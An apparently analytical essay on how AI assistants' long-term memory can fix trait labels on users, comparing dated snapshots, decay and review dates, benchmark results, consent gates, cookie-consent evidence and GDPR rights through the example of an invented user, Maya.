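A test for traits wouldn't be hard to build. An invented user could call herself disorganized in January and then, over several months, mention meeting deadlines and planning a wedding without saying she had changed. Researchers would ask for advice on her behalf and check whether the answer still assumed she was disorganized. They would also need a second invented user who called herself disorganized and then mentioned nothing relevant, to find out whether the assistant was responding to evidence or just forgetting old entries.

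OpenAI's approach also differs from snapshots in how it treats memories that seem to conflict. Its FAQ, which Thurrott quotes, describes it as a problem that saved memories could contradict one another, as with "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle." If these memories had dates, they would be two compatible events in someone's year, and an assistant could use both.

Rewriting also hides how the description changed. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that unannounced revisions make the record harder to audit, especially when the system inferred the details. OpenAI's help page lists version history among the possible controls for saved memories, but not for the newer summary. According to the software company Arize, switching back to saved memories doesn't restore an earlier summary. Gemini's summary is closer to the snapshot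 design in this respect, since users can view a history of changes.

### Forgetting, replacing and retiring

Researchers have experimented with dates in memory for several years. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, stored chats with timestamps and let old ones fade. Retention follows

$$R = e^{-t/S},$$

where $t$ is the time since the memory was last used and $S$ is its strength. Strength starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time the system recalls the memory, which also resets $t$ to zero. Taking $t$ in days, a remark that never comes up again has a retention of about 0.001 after a week. If it has come up nine times, its retention a week after the last use is about 0.5.

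Keeping a memory longer each time the assistant uses it is sensible for a friend's birthday but risky for a trait label, because the assistant's own use of the label helps it survive. *Hierarchical Memory for High-Efficiency Long-Term Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a related rule that strengthens memories when the user approves of them and weakens them when the user objects. Self-verification theory predicts that people approve of descriptions that match how they already see themselves. If so, this rule would tend to entrench those descriptions.

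MemoryBank also writes a note on the user's personality each day, then asks a model for a "highly concise and general summary" of those notes. The summary goes into the model's context along with chats that seem relevant. So the system keeps dated evidence but also gives the model an undated description of the user's personality. *CreaMem* (2026) likewise stores each experience twice, once on a timeline and once as a trait. Keeping a timeline won't protect Maya if the model can be given the trait without the timeline.

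Several newer systems come closer to the snapshot design. *SodaMem* (2026) accepts a lasting claim only if it links to the passage it came from, and records separately when the user mentioned something, when it happened and how long it was valid. The system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) retires outdated facts instead of deleting them, so it can still answer questions about the past. But both were designed around facts that a newer fact can replace. If a user drops one course and later finishes another, the second fact doesn't replace the first.

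The standard tests have the same bias toward facts. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about long chat histories. Some are *knowledge-update* questions, which check whether a system notices that something about the user has changed. In August 2024, the researchers tried 97 of the 500 questions on commercial assistants, using short histories. ChatGPT running GPT-4o got 58% right and tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on. GPT-4o got 92% right when it was given the whole history. Newer memory systems have also struggled to beat a model that reads the full history. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system scored 65.6% on LongMemEval using DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the same model with the full history scored 66.6%.

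The 164 user attributes behind LongMemEval's questions cover lifestyle, belongings, life events, situations and demographics, with no category for character. Its grading instructions, reproduced in *Chain-of-Memory* (2026), also count an answer as correct if it contains the update, even if it repeats the outdated fact. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) blames this rule for a drop from 85.9% to 79.5% on knowledge-update questions when its system filtered out superseded facts. Under such a rule, an answer could call Maya someone who struggles to finish things, add that she recently passed a course, and get full marks. A useful test for traits would have to grade the advice the assistant gives.

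### Getting a model to use the date

Even a dated entry can lose the hint that a fact may be temporary when a model writes it down. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida", and asked them to store each as a note. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works" and left the other statement alone, while the reverse never happened.

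The memory product mem0 did this to 49 of 128 statements. It also removed the phrase "at the moment" from 104 of 128 notes, usually leaving only a date to mark the time. Similarly, "I'm struggling to finish things at the moment" could become "Struggles to finish things (March 12)", which has the correct date but presents a temporary difficulty as a trait.

Telling models to preserve tense solved the problem for some and made it worse for others. Keeping the user's words worked better in an exploratory test. One model that read the notes, GLM-5.2, acted on 64% of "works" notes without checking with the user, but on only 40% of "is working" notes. That difference disappeared when the notes were free paraphrases and returned when they kept the original wording. Not every model was more careful with "is working", and one was less careful, but quoting the user takes little effort and loses no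 information.

A model may also ignore a date included in its input. In another of Panthi and colleagues' tests, models used at least 59 of 60 facts whose stated end month had already passed. They were much more careful in a task that showed the note's date and today's date and allowed "unknown" as an answer. The tasks differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which change helped, but a memory system could easily adopt all of them.

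Having software compare the dates and give the model the result in words may help more. Song, Zhuang and Shi (2026) tested this in *TEM* with 420 questions about where invented people lived, what they did for work and what they drank, now or in the past. The table gives the share of answers that contained the right name.

| Model | Only the latest fact | All facts, in order | All facts, old ones marked "historical" |
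|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 20% | 76% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 30% | 48% | 98% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 41% | 75% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35% | 55% | 97% |

The last two columns contain the same facts in the same order, so the difference between them comes entirely from the word "historical". Llama did worse when the old facts were kept unmarked than when they were removed, so storing snapshots without marking the old ones could do more harm than storing none. The scoring was generous, since an answer that listed every address would have counted as right. The models were small, and the markings made almost no difference on LoCoMo, a public set of questions about long conversations.

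For Maya, the label "nine months old; one later remark points the other way" would be more accurate than "historical", because finishing a course doesn't prove that her follow-through has changed. *MoM* (2026) similarly uses a model to judge whether two remarks conflict, and the dates alone to determine which is older.

Chao and colleagues, whose tests showed how often models rely on stale memories, also built a prototype called CUPMem. When new evidence arrives, it reviews related entries and marks them as active, stale or unknown. With GPT-4o Mini, CUPMem raised accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. It answered correctly about 90% of the time when asked directly whether an old fact still held, and 75% to 78% of the time when a question was worded as if the old fact were still true. On ordinary requests that didn't mention the change, its accuracy was only 32% to 43%. So an assistant with such a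 memory might correctly deny that Maya never finishes anything, but still recommend the taster when she asks what to study.

### When accurate snapshots add up to a label

The model can still produce trait labels when it answers, even if none are stored. If its context contains six dated entries about unfinished projects, it will probably infer a pattern. *The Memory Trap* (2026) finds that AI agents overgeneralize from harmless past interactions, and can do so even when the record is accurate.

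Sometimes the pattern is real and Maya would want to know about it. But dates don't correct for people's tendency to bring an assistant mostly their problems. In the earlier example, Maya finished eight of the ten projects she started, yet about 71% of the projects she mentioned were unfinished, and dating every entry correctly wouldn't change that figure.

Dates can at least prevent double counting. If Maya brings up the same two dropped courses in March, April and June, a system that stores only when she mentioned them has three pieces of evidence against her. A system that also stores when she dropped them can tell that there were only two courses. Without that check, dates could make things worse. The system in *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) uses timestamps to score how stable each item in a profile is and gives priority to stable preferences. If it treated traits the same way, a complaint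 Maya repeated for a year might look like a stable part of her character.

Periodic rewriting creates labels too. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an agent whose notes on simulated science tasks came to include the advice that a lighter, fire or oven may be necessary to change the state of a substance, even though many such tasks require cooling. A system that regularly condenses Maya's snapshots to save space could overgeneralize in the same way, so it should keep the originals and treat any summary as disposable.

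### What to throw away

Deleting an old entry stops it from misleading anyone, but also removes evidence of change. If the assistant's memory includes both the two courses Maya dropped and the three she later finished, it can tell her that she has improved and ask what made the difference. If the entry about the dropped courses has been deleted, the memory shows only that she finished three. In Song and colleagues' tests, memory systems that kept only the latest fact could answer at most 8% of questions about where someone had lived before their latest move.

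Keeping everything doesn't work either. *DynamicMem* (2026) followed simulated users for 15 months across 16 apps and found that none of five memory systems could both retain what stayed true and replace what changed. Whatever helped a system keep stable facts tended to stop it from updating changed ones. *EvalMem* (2026) found that all seven systems it tested did worse on a benchmark built around changing circumstances, by an average of 7.3 percentage points. The hardest cases were "rollbacks", presumably changes that later reversed. People's habits often reverse in this way. For example, Maya may finish three courses and then drop the fourth.

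A review date is a reasonable compromise, because it takes an entry out of everyday use without destroying it. The right interval depends on how quickly that kind of fact goes out of date. If half of all remarks of a certain kind stop being true within $h$ months, the chance that one still holds after $t$ months is roughly

$$2^{-t/h}.$$

With $h = 12$, the chance falls below 70% after about six months, so September would be a sensible time to review something Maya said in March. Nobody seems to have measured $h$ for remarks about character. It is probably short for "I can't concentrate lately" and long for "I'm shy", so the review interval should depend on the remark.

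### Whether a date would protect Maya's view of herself

All of these tests measure what software does. No published trial seems to have tested whether dated memories affect people's self-concepts differently from undated ones, and a dated entry could still have a lasting effect. If Maya has already concluded that she is a quitter, that belief may outlast the evidence for it, as beliefs based on false test scores did in the experiments on belief perseverance. A snapshot may also be more persuasive than a label, because she would probably find it harder to dismiss her own dated words than a machine's guess that she "struggles to finish what she starts". The office workers who saw excerpts from their own meetings did change some of their self-ratings.

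A short experiment could test this. Researchers would find a real remark in each participant's chats and show it to them in one of three randomly chosen forms: a trait ("struggles to finish courses"), an act ("dropped two courses") or a dated act ("mentioned in March that she had dropped two courses"). Participants would then rate themselves on the trait. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the wording matters, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of adding the date. A fourth group could see the dated act together with later evidence against it, which might well matter more than the date. The researchers should also measure self-esteem beforehand, since Ross and Wilson's results suggest that a date will help less for people who already think badly of themselves.

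## Asking for consent before storing or using a memory

The assistant can use a date to work out how old Maya's remark is, but she may not want the remark in her profile at all. A *consent gate* requires her agreement before the assistant stores, uses or mentions a memory. She might agree to only some of these. For example, she might welcome advice that takes her dropped courses into account but hate being reminded of them.

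### Permission to store, to use and to mention

| Permission | How Maya could give it | What happens if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| To store | After the March chat, she sees the proposed entry and decides whether to keep it | The remark stays in that chat and doesn't enter her profile |
| To use silently | She sets a rule, such as "use my study history only for advice about courses" | The software leaves the entry out of the model's context |
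| To mention | She sets a rule, or answers a question when the subject comes up | The entry may shape the advice, but the answer doesn't refer to it |

An assistant needs a standing rule for when it may use a memory without mentioning it. If it asked a student each time whether it could take her dropped courses into account, the question itself would mention them.

When a user refuses to let an assistant store or use a memory, software can enforce the refusal by keeping the memory out of the database or the model's context. Once the memory is in the context, keeping it out of the answer depends entirely on the model complying with the refusal.

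The system also has to record a refusal so that it continues to apply. ChatGPT keeps synthesizing its memory from old chats, so a label that Maya rejects could come back later in different words. The record is preferably a general rule, such as "no statements about follow-through", because storing the rejected sentence would keep the label she refused.

### Saving first and correcting later

Today's assistants mostly save memories first and let users object afterward. In the audit by Dash and colleagues, ChatGPT had saved 96% of entries without a request. Zaman and Hoque (2026) found a similar share, 95.36%, in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, which examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for requests in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu as well as English and allowed for misspellings, which makes their count more convincing than the earlier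 one. Both audits cover the saved list that ChatGPT relied on before June 2026.

The controls users get afterward can be confusing. OpenAI offers a "Don't mention this again" option, which reduces future references to something but doesn't delete its source. OpenAI's help page doesn't make clear whether the information can still shape advice. If it can, clicking the option could leave the assistant acting on a label without stating it, which Maya probably wouldn't want. To remove the information completely, she has to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any file or connected app that also contains it.

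Claude's users can turn memory off for a single chat, but Anthropic says they must do so before it starts. Maya would need to know before the chat that she was going to say something she would regret.

Many people don't find a chatbot's memory settings. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, gave 15 people a chatbot with ordinary memory settings and asked them to imagine that they had told it something they didn't want it to keep. Only three found the settings. Seven told the chatbot to forget, and one of them immediately tested whether it had. The chatbot said it didn't remember, but the information was still visible in the chat, and the participant didn't believe the chatbot. All 15 had wanted an AI to forget something before the study, so the average user would probably be no more likely to find the settings.

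### What users of AI companions wanted

For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters. Six exploratory interviews led them to focus on memory. They then asked the other eight users about times when a companion had remembered, forgotten or brought up something about them, and drew eight themes from these conversations.

One theme was outdated memories. One user's companion brought up a cold from weeks earlier, and another user thought a week was long enough for it to remember a passing mood. A third complained that "even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded."

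Users also objected to fixed personality labels. One companion treated its user as introverted in every situation, although the user was sometimes outgoing. The user found that explicitly correcting the companion could help.

Users wanted control at different points. One wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while another wanted a list of memories she could edit and mark as outdated. Nobody argued against being asked, but Guo and colleagues sensibly don't treat that as support for asking before every use.

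Users also complained about reminders at bad moments, returns to subjects they had closed, and details that the companion invented, attributed to the wrong person or repeated too often. But they liked being remembered, and were frustrated when a companion ignored what they had told it. They preferred it to return to an earlier topic naturally, without announcing that it remembered. These comments came from only eight people, several of whom were talking about role-play, so they can't show how common such reactions are, but they do show that a gate could fail by blocking too much as well as too little.

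### Reconsider

Guo and colleagues turned the themes into Reconsider, a prompt with five checks for a model to run on each stored memory before answering. For example, Maya might ask in December about the accounting certificate while the memory still contains "struggles to finish what she starts".

1. Validity: whose information is it, and does it still hold? Maya has since passed a bookkeeping course, so the label is doubtful.
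2. Boundary and permission: has she restricted its use? If she has asked the assistant not to raise the subject, it must not hint at it either.
3. Marginal value: would the answer be worse without it? The label adds little, though knowing why she dropped the courses might help.
4. Present justification: is there a reason to use it now? She is asking about a course, so there may be.
5. Scope: how much does the memory support? Two dropped courses can justify a question about those courses but not a verdict on her character.

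The model can then ignore each memory, let it silently shape the answer, mention it, or ask first. A question should be easy to decline and shouldn't reveal the memory, so the assistant might ask Maya, "Would it help to think about what has worked for you in past courses?"

The model still receives every memory, including the ones it should ignore, so Reconsider relies on the model following instructions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that actually blocking forbidden memories would require software that removes them before they reach the model.

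To test it, they wrote 80 scenarios based on the interviews. Five models answered each one twice, once with Reconsider and once with a few brief rules, which produced 400 pairs of answers. Two AI models, GPT-6 Pro and Fable 5.1, judged which answer in each pair was better without being told which one used Reconsider. The table gives Reconsider's wins minus its losses as a percentage of all pairs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

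| Model that wrote the answers | Judged by GPT-6 Pro | Judged by Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | −6.2 (−21.2 to 8.8) | 17.5 (0.0 to 35.0) |
| Claude | 2.5 (−15.0 to 21.2) | 5.0 (−13.8 to 25.0) |
| Gemini | 21.2 (6.2 to 36.2) | 38.8 (21.2 to 56.2) |
| Grok | 17.5 (2.5 to 32.5) | 17.5 (−2.5 to 36.2) |
| DeepSeek | 41.2 (25.0 to 56.2) | 35.0 (16.2 to 52.5) |
| All | 15.3 (7.0 to 23.8) | 22.8 (13.3 to 32.8) |

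The overall margins favor Reconsider, but those for GPT and Claude aren't distinguishable from zero. Only Gemini and DeepSeek clearly improved according to both judges. No users rated the answers. When both judges picked a winner, they picked the same one only 68% of the time. They disagreed most about answers written by GPT, which comes from the same company as one of the judges.

Much of the improvement may also come from the Reconsider prompt's general advice on good conversation rather than its memory rules. Guo and colleagues removed the memory rules and compared the result with the full prompt, using DeepSeek and Claude. With DeepSeek, the full prompt's margins were 10.0 and 8.8, about a quarter of its margins over the brief rules. With both models combined, the margins were 5.6 and 7.5, each only about one standard error from zero.

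In one example, a user who had been anxious about an exam wanted to celebrate finishing it. With the brief memory rules, DeepSeek suggested putting aside "those worries about 'possibly failing'", which brought them up again. With Reconsider, it just helped plan the evening. In another case, Reconsider made Grok too cautious. When a user couldn't sleep because of "that thing", Grok asked what it was without suggesting either of the two problems it knew about.

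### What cookie notices show about clicking "yes"

The best evidence on how people respond to consent requests comes from cookie notices. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) showed different notices to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. Some saw a list of cookie categories with every box already ticked, and others saw the same list with the optional boxes unticked. Among those who accepted or declined everything, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were ticked, compared with 0.16% (two of 1,239 people) when the optional boxes were unticked. Data from about 2,000 other websites showed a similar gap, 98.84% against 5.59%.

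Of 61 visitors who had clicked a notice and answered a survey, only 11 said they had clicked to protect their privacy, while 44 said they had clicked because the notice annoyed them and 13 out of habit (they could give several reasons). Very few visitors took the survey, so these numbers are rough.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues used a browser plugin to test consent notices on 40 people. Removing the refuse button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. They also checked 680 British websites and found that only 11.8% met the minimum requirements they derived from European law.

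A company could get almost any approval rate it wanted for memories by choosing the default, and it usually benefits from fuller profiles. If 90% of users clicked "Save", that would be weak evidence of what they wanted.

Maya would probably pay more attention to a question about her character than to one about cookies, though too many questions would still tire her. In interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), one disabled user expected controls over what an assistant shares between chats to be "overwhelming", but wanted a way to make it forget health symptoms.

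*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which describes a way to learn how people want assistants to use their memories, warns against treating a prediction of a user's answer as consent.

### Deciding once, by category

Users could instead set rules in advance. Xu and colleagues collected 179 cases in which 146 people had wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted the disclosures into 15 categories. One category, "negative self-image", includes feeling incompetent or unsuccessful. Anthropic's published list of sensitive topics doesn't explicitly include it.

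They then built FENCE, a chatbot whose users choose which categories to keep out of memory. All 15 categories are protected by default. A model checks each message, and if one falls into a protected category, the whole conversation stays out of memory unless the user decides otherwise. The 15 people who had struggled with ordinary memory settings also tried FENCE. Twelve understood its memory better, and most found it easier to use and trusted it more, but it didn't clearly reduce their mental effort. They used it for one session with made-up scenarios, so how well it works over months is unknown.

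FENCE might still miss Maya's label, because "I've already dropped two courses" is a plain fact that becomes a judgment about her only when a model later summarizes it. A system like FENCE would need to check what it writes about her as well as what she types.

Asking for consent could also create a label. FENCE shows, above the message box, the categories it has detected. Participants liked this because it explained what the software was doing, but someone who has just called herself a failure might not want to see her chat marked "negative self-image".

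Blocking whole conversations also loses useful information. If Maya calls herself hopeless and mentions passing her bookkeeping course in the same chat, FENCE discards the news about the course, which is the best evidence in her favor.

On 1,300 test messages, its model missed 18% of the categories that the researchers had marked, and 32% of the categories it flagged were wrong. About four-fifths of those messages were sensitive. Far fewer are in ordinary use, so a larger share of the flags would probably be wrong.

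### Profiles that people can dispute

Educational software has a longer history of showing people what it has concluded about them. Many tutoring programs estimate what a student knows, and an *open learner model* lets the student see that estimate. In 1995 Susan Bull and Helen Pain described Mr Collins, a program that taught pronoun placement in Portuguese. It showed its estimate beside the student's own, and a student who disagreed could argue the point or take a quick test.

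An assistant could borrow the idea of keeping both views by storing Maya's explanation beside the evidence when she disputes a line. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) similarly recommends that companion agents show users a memory that separates what they said from how the system interpreted it. One user interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) went further and thought that users should edit memories themselves, with no need for a model to refine them.

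But Maya can't use a quick test to settle an argument about how persistent she is. Persistence probably also matters more than skill with pronouns to how people see themselves. The office workers who inspected their ASPECT profiles revised some of their self-ratings, so seeing a profile of their character can change how people rate themselves.

### When the question contains the label

The most obvious way to get Maya's consent would be to ask, "Save that you struggle to finish things?" But this would tell her about a label that the assistant would otherwise only have acted on. If she says no, the label won't be saved to her profile, but she may still remember it.

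Her answer may also reflect how she already sees herself more than whether the label is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant proposes this label to 100 people who think of themselves as quitters and 100 who don't, and that it is false for 40 in each group. If the first group approves it 80% of the time and the second 20%, whether or not it is true, the consent gate lets through 32 false labels in the first group and 8 in the second. That removes half of the false labels, but four-fifths of the remaining ones belong to people who already thought badly of themselves. If self-verification theory is right, the real pattern should look similar, and a consent gate would protect people from shift much better than from entrenchment.

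On the other hand, Swann and Hill's experiment suggests that a chance to contest a label reduces its effect, though Kaufman's results make this less certain. A "No" button also gives Maya less chance to contest a label than Swann and Hill's participants had, since they could show their partner that the description was wrong. A text box where she could write "my shifts kept changing" would be closer to what they had. Neither the button nor the box would help someone who is saddened by the label but agrees with it.

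Better wording might avoid much of the problem. The assistant could ask about what happened, such as "Keep a note that you dropped two courses, for advice about studying?", which tells Maya nothing she hasn't just said. During setup, it could ask whether it may store general statements about her character, without proposing any. The timing of the request matters too, because some of Xu and colleagues' participants described confiding in an AI late at night or in the heat of the moment, when they would be in no state to judge a statement about themselves.

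Researchers could test this by generating a trait label from each participant's chats. One group would only read the label, another would choose whether to keep it, and a third would also write a reply. A fourth would answer the general question without seeing the label. If being able to contest the label protects people, the self-views of those who write a reply should shift toward it less than the self-views of those who only read it. Researchers should separately analyze people whose label already fits their self-view, and follow them long enough to see whether their self-views later change more slowly.

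### Rights over an inferred trait

European law gives Maya several rights over her profile, but it doesn't require a company to ask for her consent before storing or using most of it. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR. The rules are stricter for special categories of data, such as health, but these don't include information about her follow-through.

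Nouwens and colleagues explain that if a company relies on consent, users must give it by a clear action and for a specific purpose, that pre-ticked boxes don't count, and that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If a user lets an assistant use its memories of them to give better study advice, that consent wouldn't cover targeted ads.

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behavior. "Struggles to finish what she starts" fits that definition well, so Maya's right of access should cover the line even if ChatGPT's summary leaves it out. Zaman and Hoque found no memory entries in ChatGPT's standard data export after the system changed, so using this right may now take more effort than it did for Dash and colleagues' participants. The legal right doesn't depend on that export, and she could still request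 the profile directly.

Maya can also have inaccurate data corrected, but it is hard to say when a judgment is inaccurate. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an Irish accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments are personal data, so opinions about someone can count. It also held that accuracy depends on why the data was collected. A candidate can't use the right to change his wrong answers, because they accurately record what he knew at the time. By the same reasoning, a memory that reads "dropped two courses, mentioned in March" would be hard to challenge. An undated claim that Maya struggles to finish things is easier to dispute, because it describes her now. If she can't prove it false, she may still be able to have missing facts added, such as the courses she has finished.

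If the company relies on its legitimate interests, Maya can object to the profiling, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone, but only when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Recommending a two-week taster probably doesn't qualify, since she makes the final choice, but automatically rejecting her application for the certificate might.

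Most of these rights help only after the company has stored the label and Maya has found out about it. The GDPR's principles of data minimization and protection by default apply earlier, but as Xu and colleagues point out, they don't specify how an assistant should decide which parts of a chat become memories.

### What to put behind the gate

Asking before saving every memory is more practical than it sounds. In Dash and colleagues' audit, people who had any memories had about 32 each after at least 90 days of use, and Zaman and Hoque's users averaged about nine. Many people see more cookie notices than that in a month. But ChatGPT now revises a whole summary in the background, and asking about each revision would be far more tiresome. People who have approved 20 harmless entries about pets and recipes may also approve the next one without reading it.

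Asking only about trait labels would mean far fewer questions. If one entry in 20 were a label (another invented figure), someone with 32 entries would get one or two. But this policy would drop the harmless questions and keep the riskiest ones, which put a label in front of the user.

A system that stores no trait labels doesn't need to ask users about them. Users who want such labels could write their own. If Maya types "remember that I work best with deadlines", she has chosen the wording and when to save it. The software would still miss some labels, and the model could infer others, as with snapshots.

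The most promising design combines this policy with dates. The assistant would not write its own trait labels. It would store events as dated snapshots, in categories that Maya had approved in advance, and use her study history only for questions about studying. Her permission would expire on the review date unless she renewed it. Expiry should be the default because, as the cookie experiments showed, most people don't change defaults.

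In September, the assistant could ask Maya to renew her consent by saying, "In March you mentioned dropping two courses, and in August you passed one. Should I keep both for advice about studying?" She can answer that without deciding what kind of person she is.
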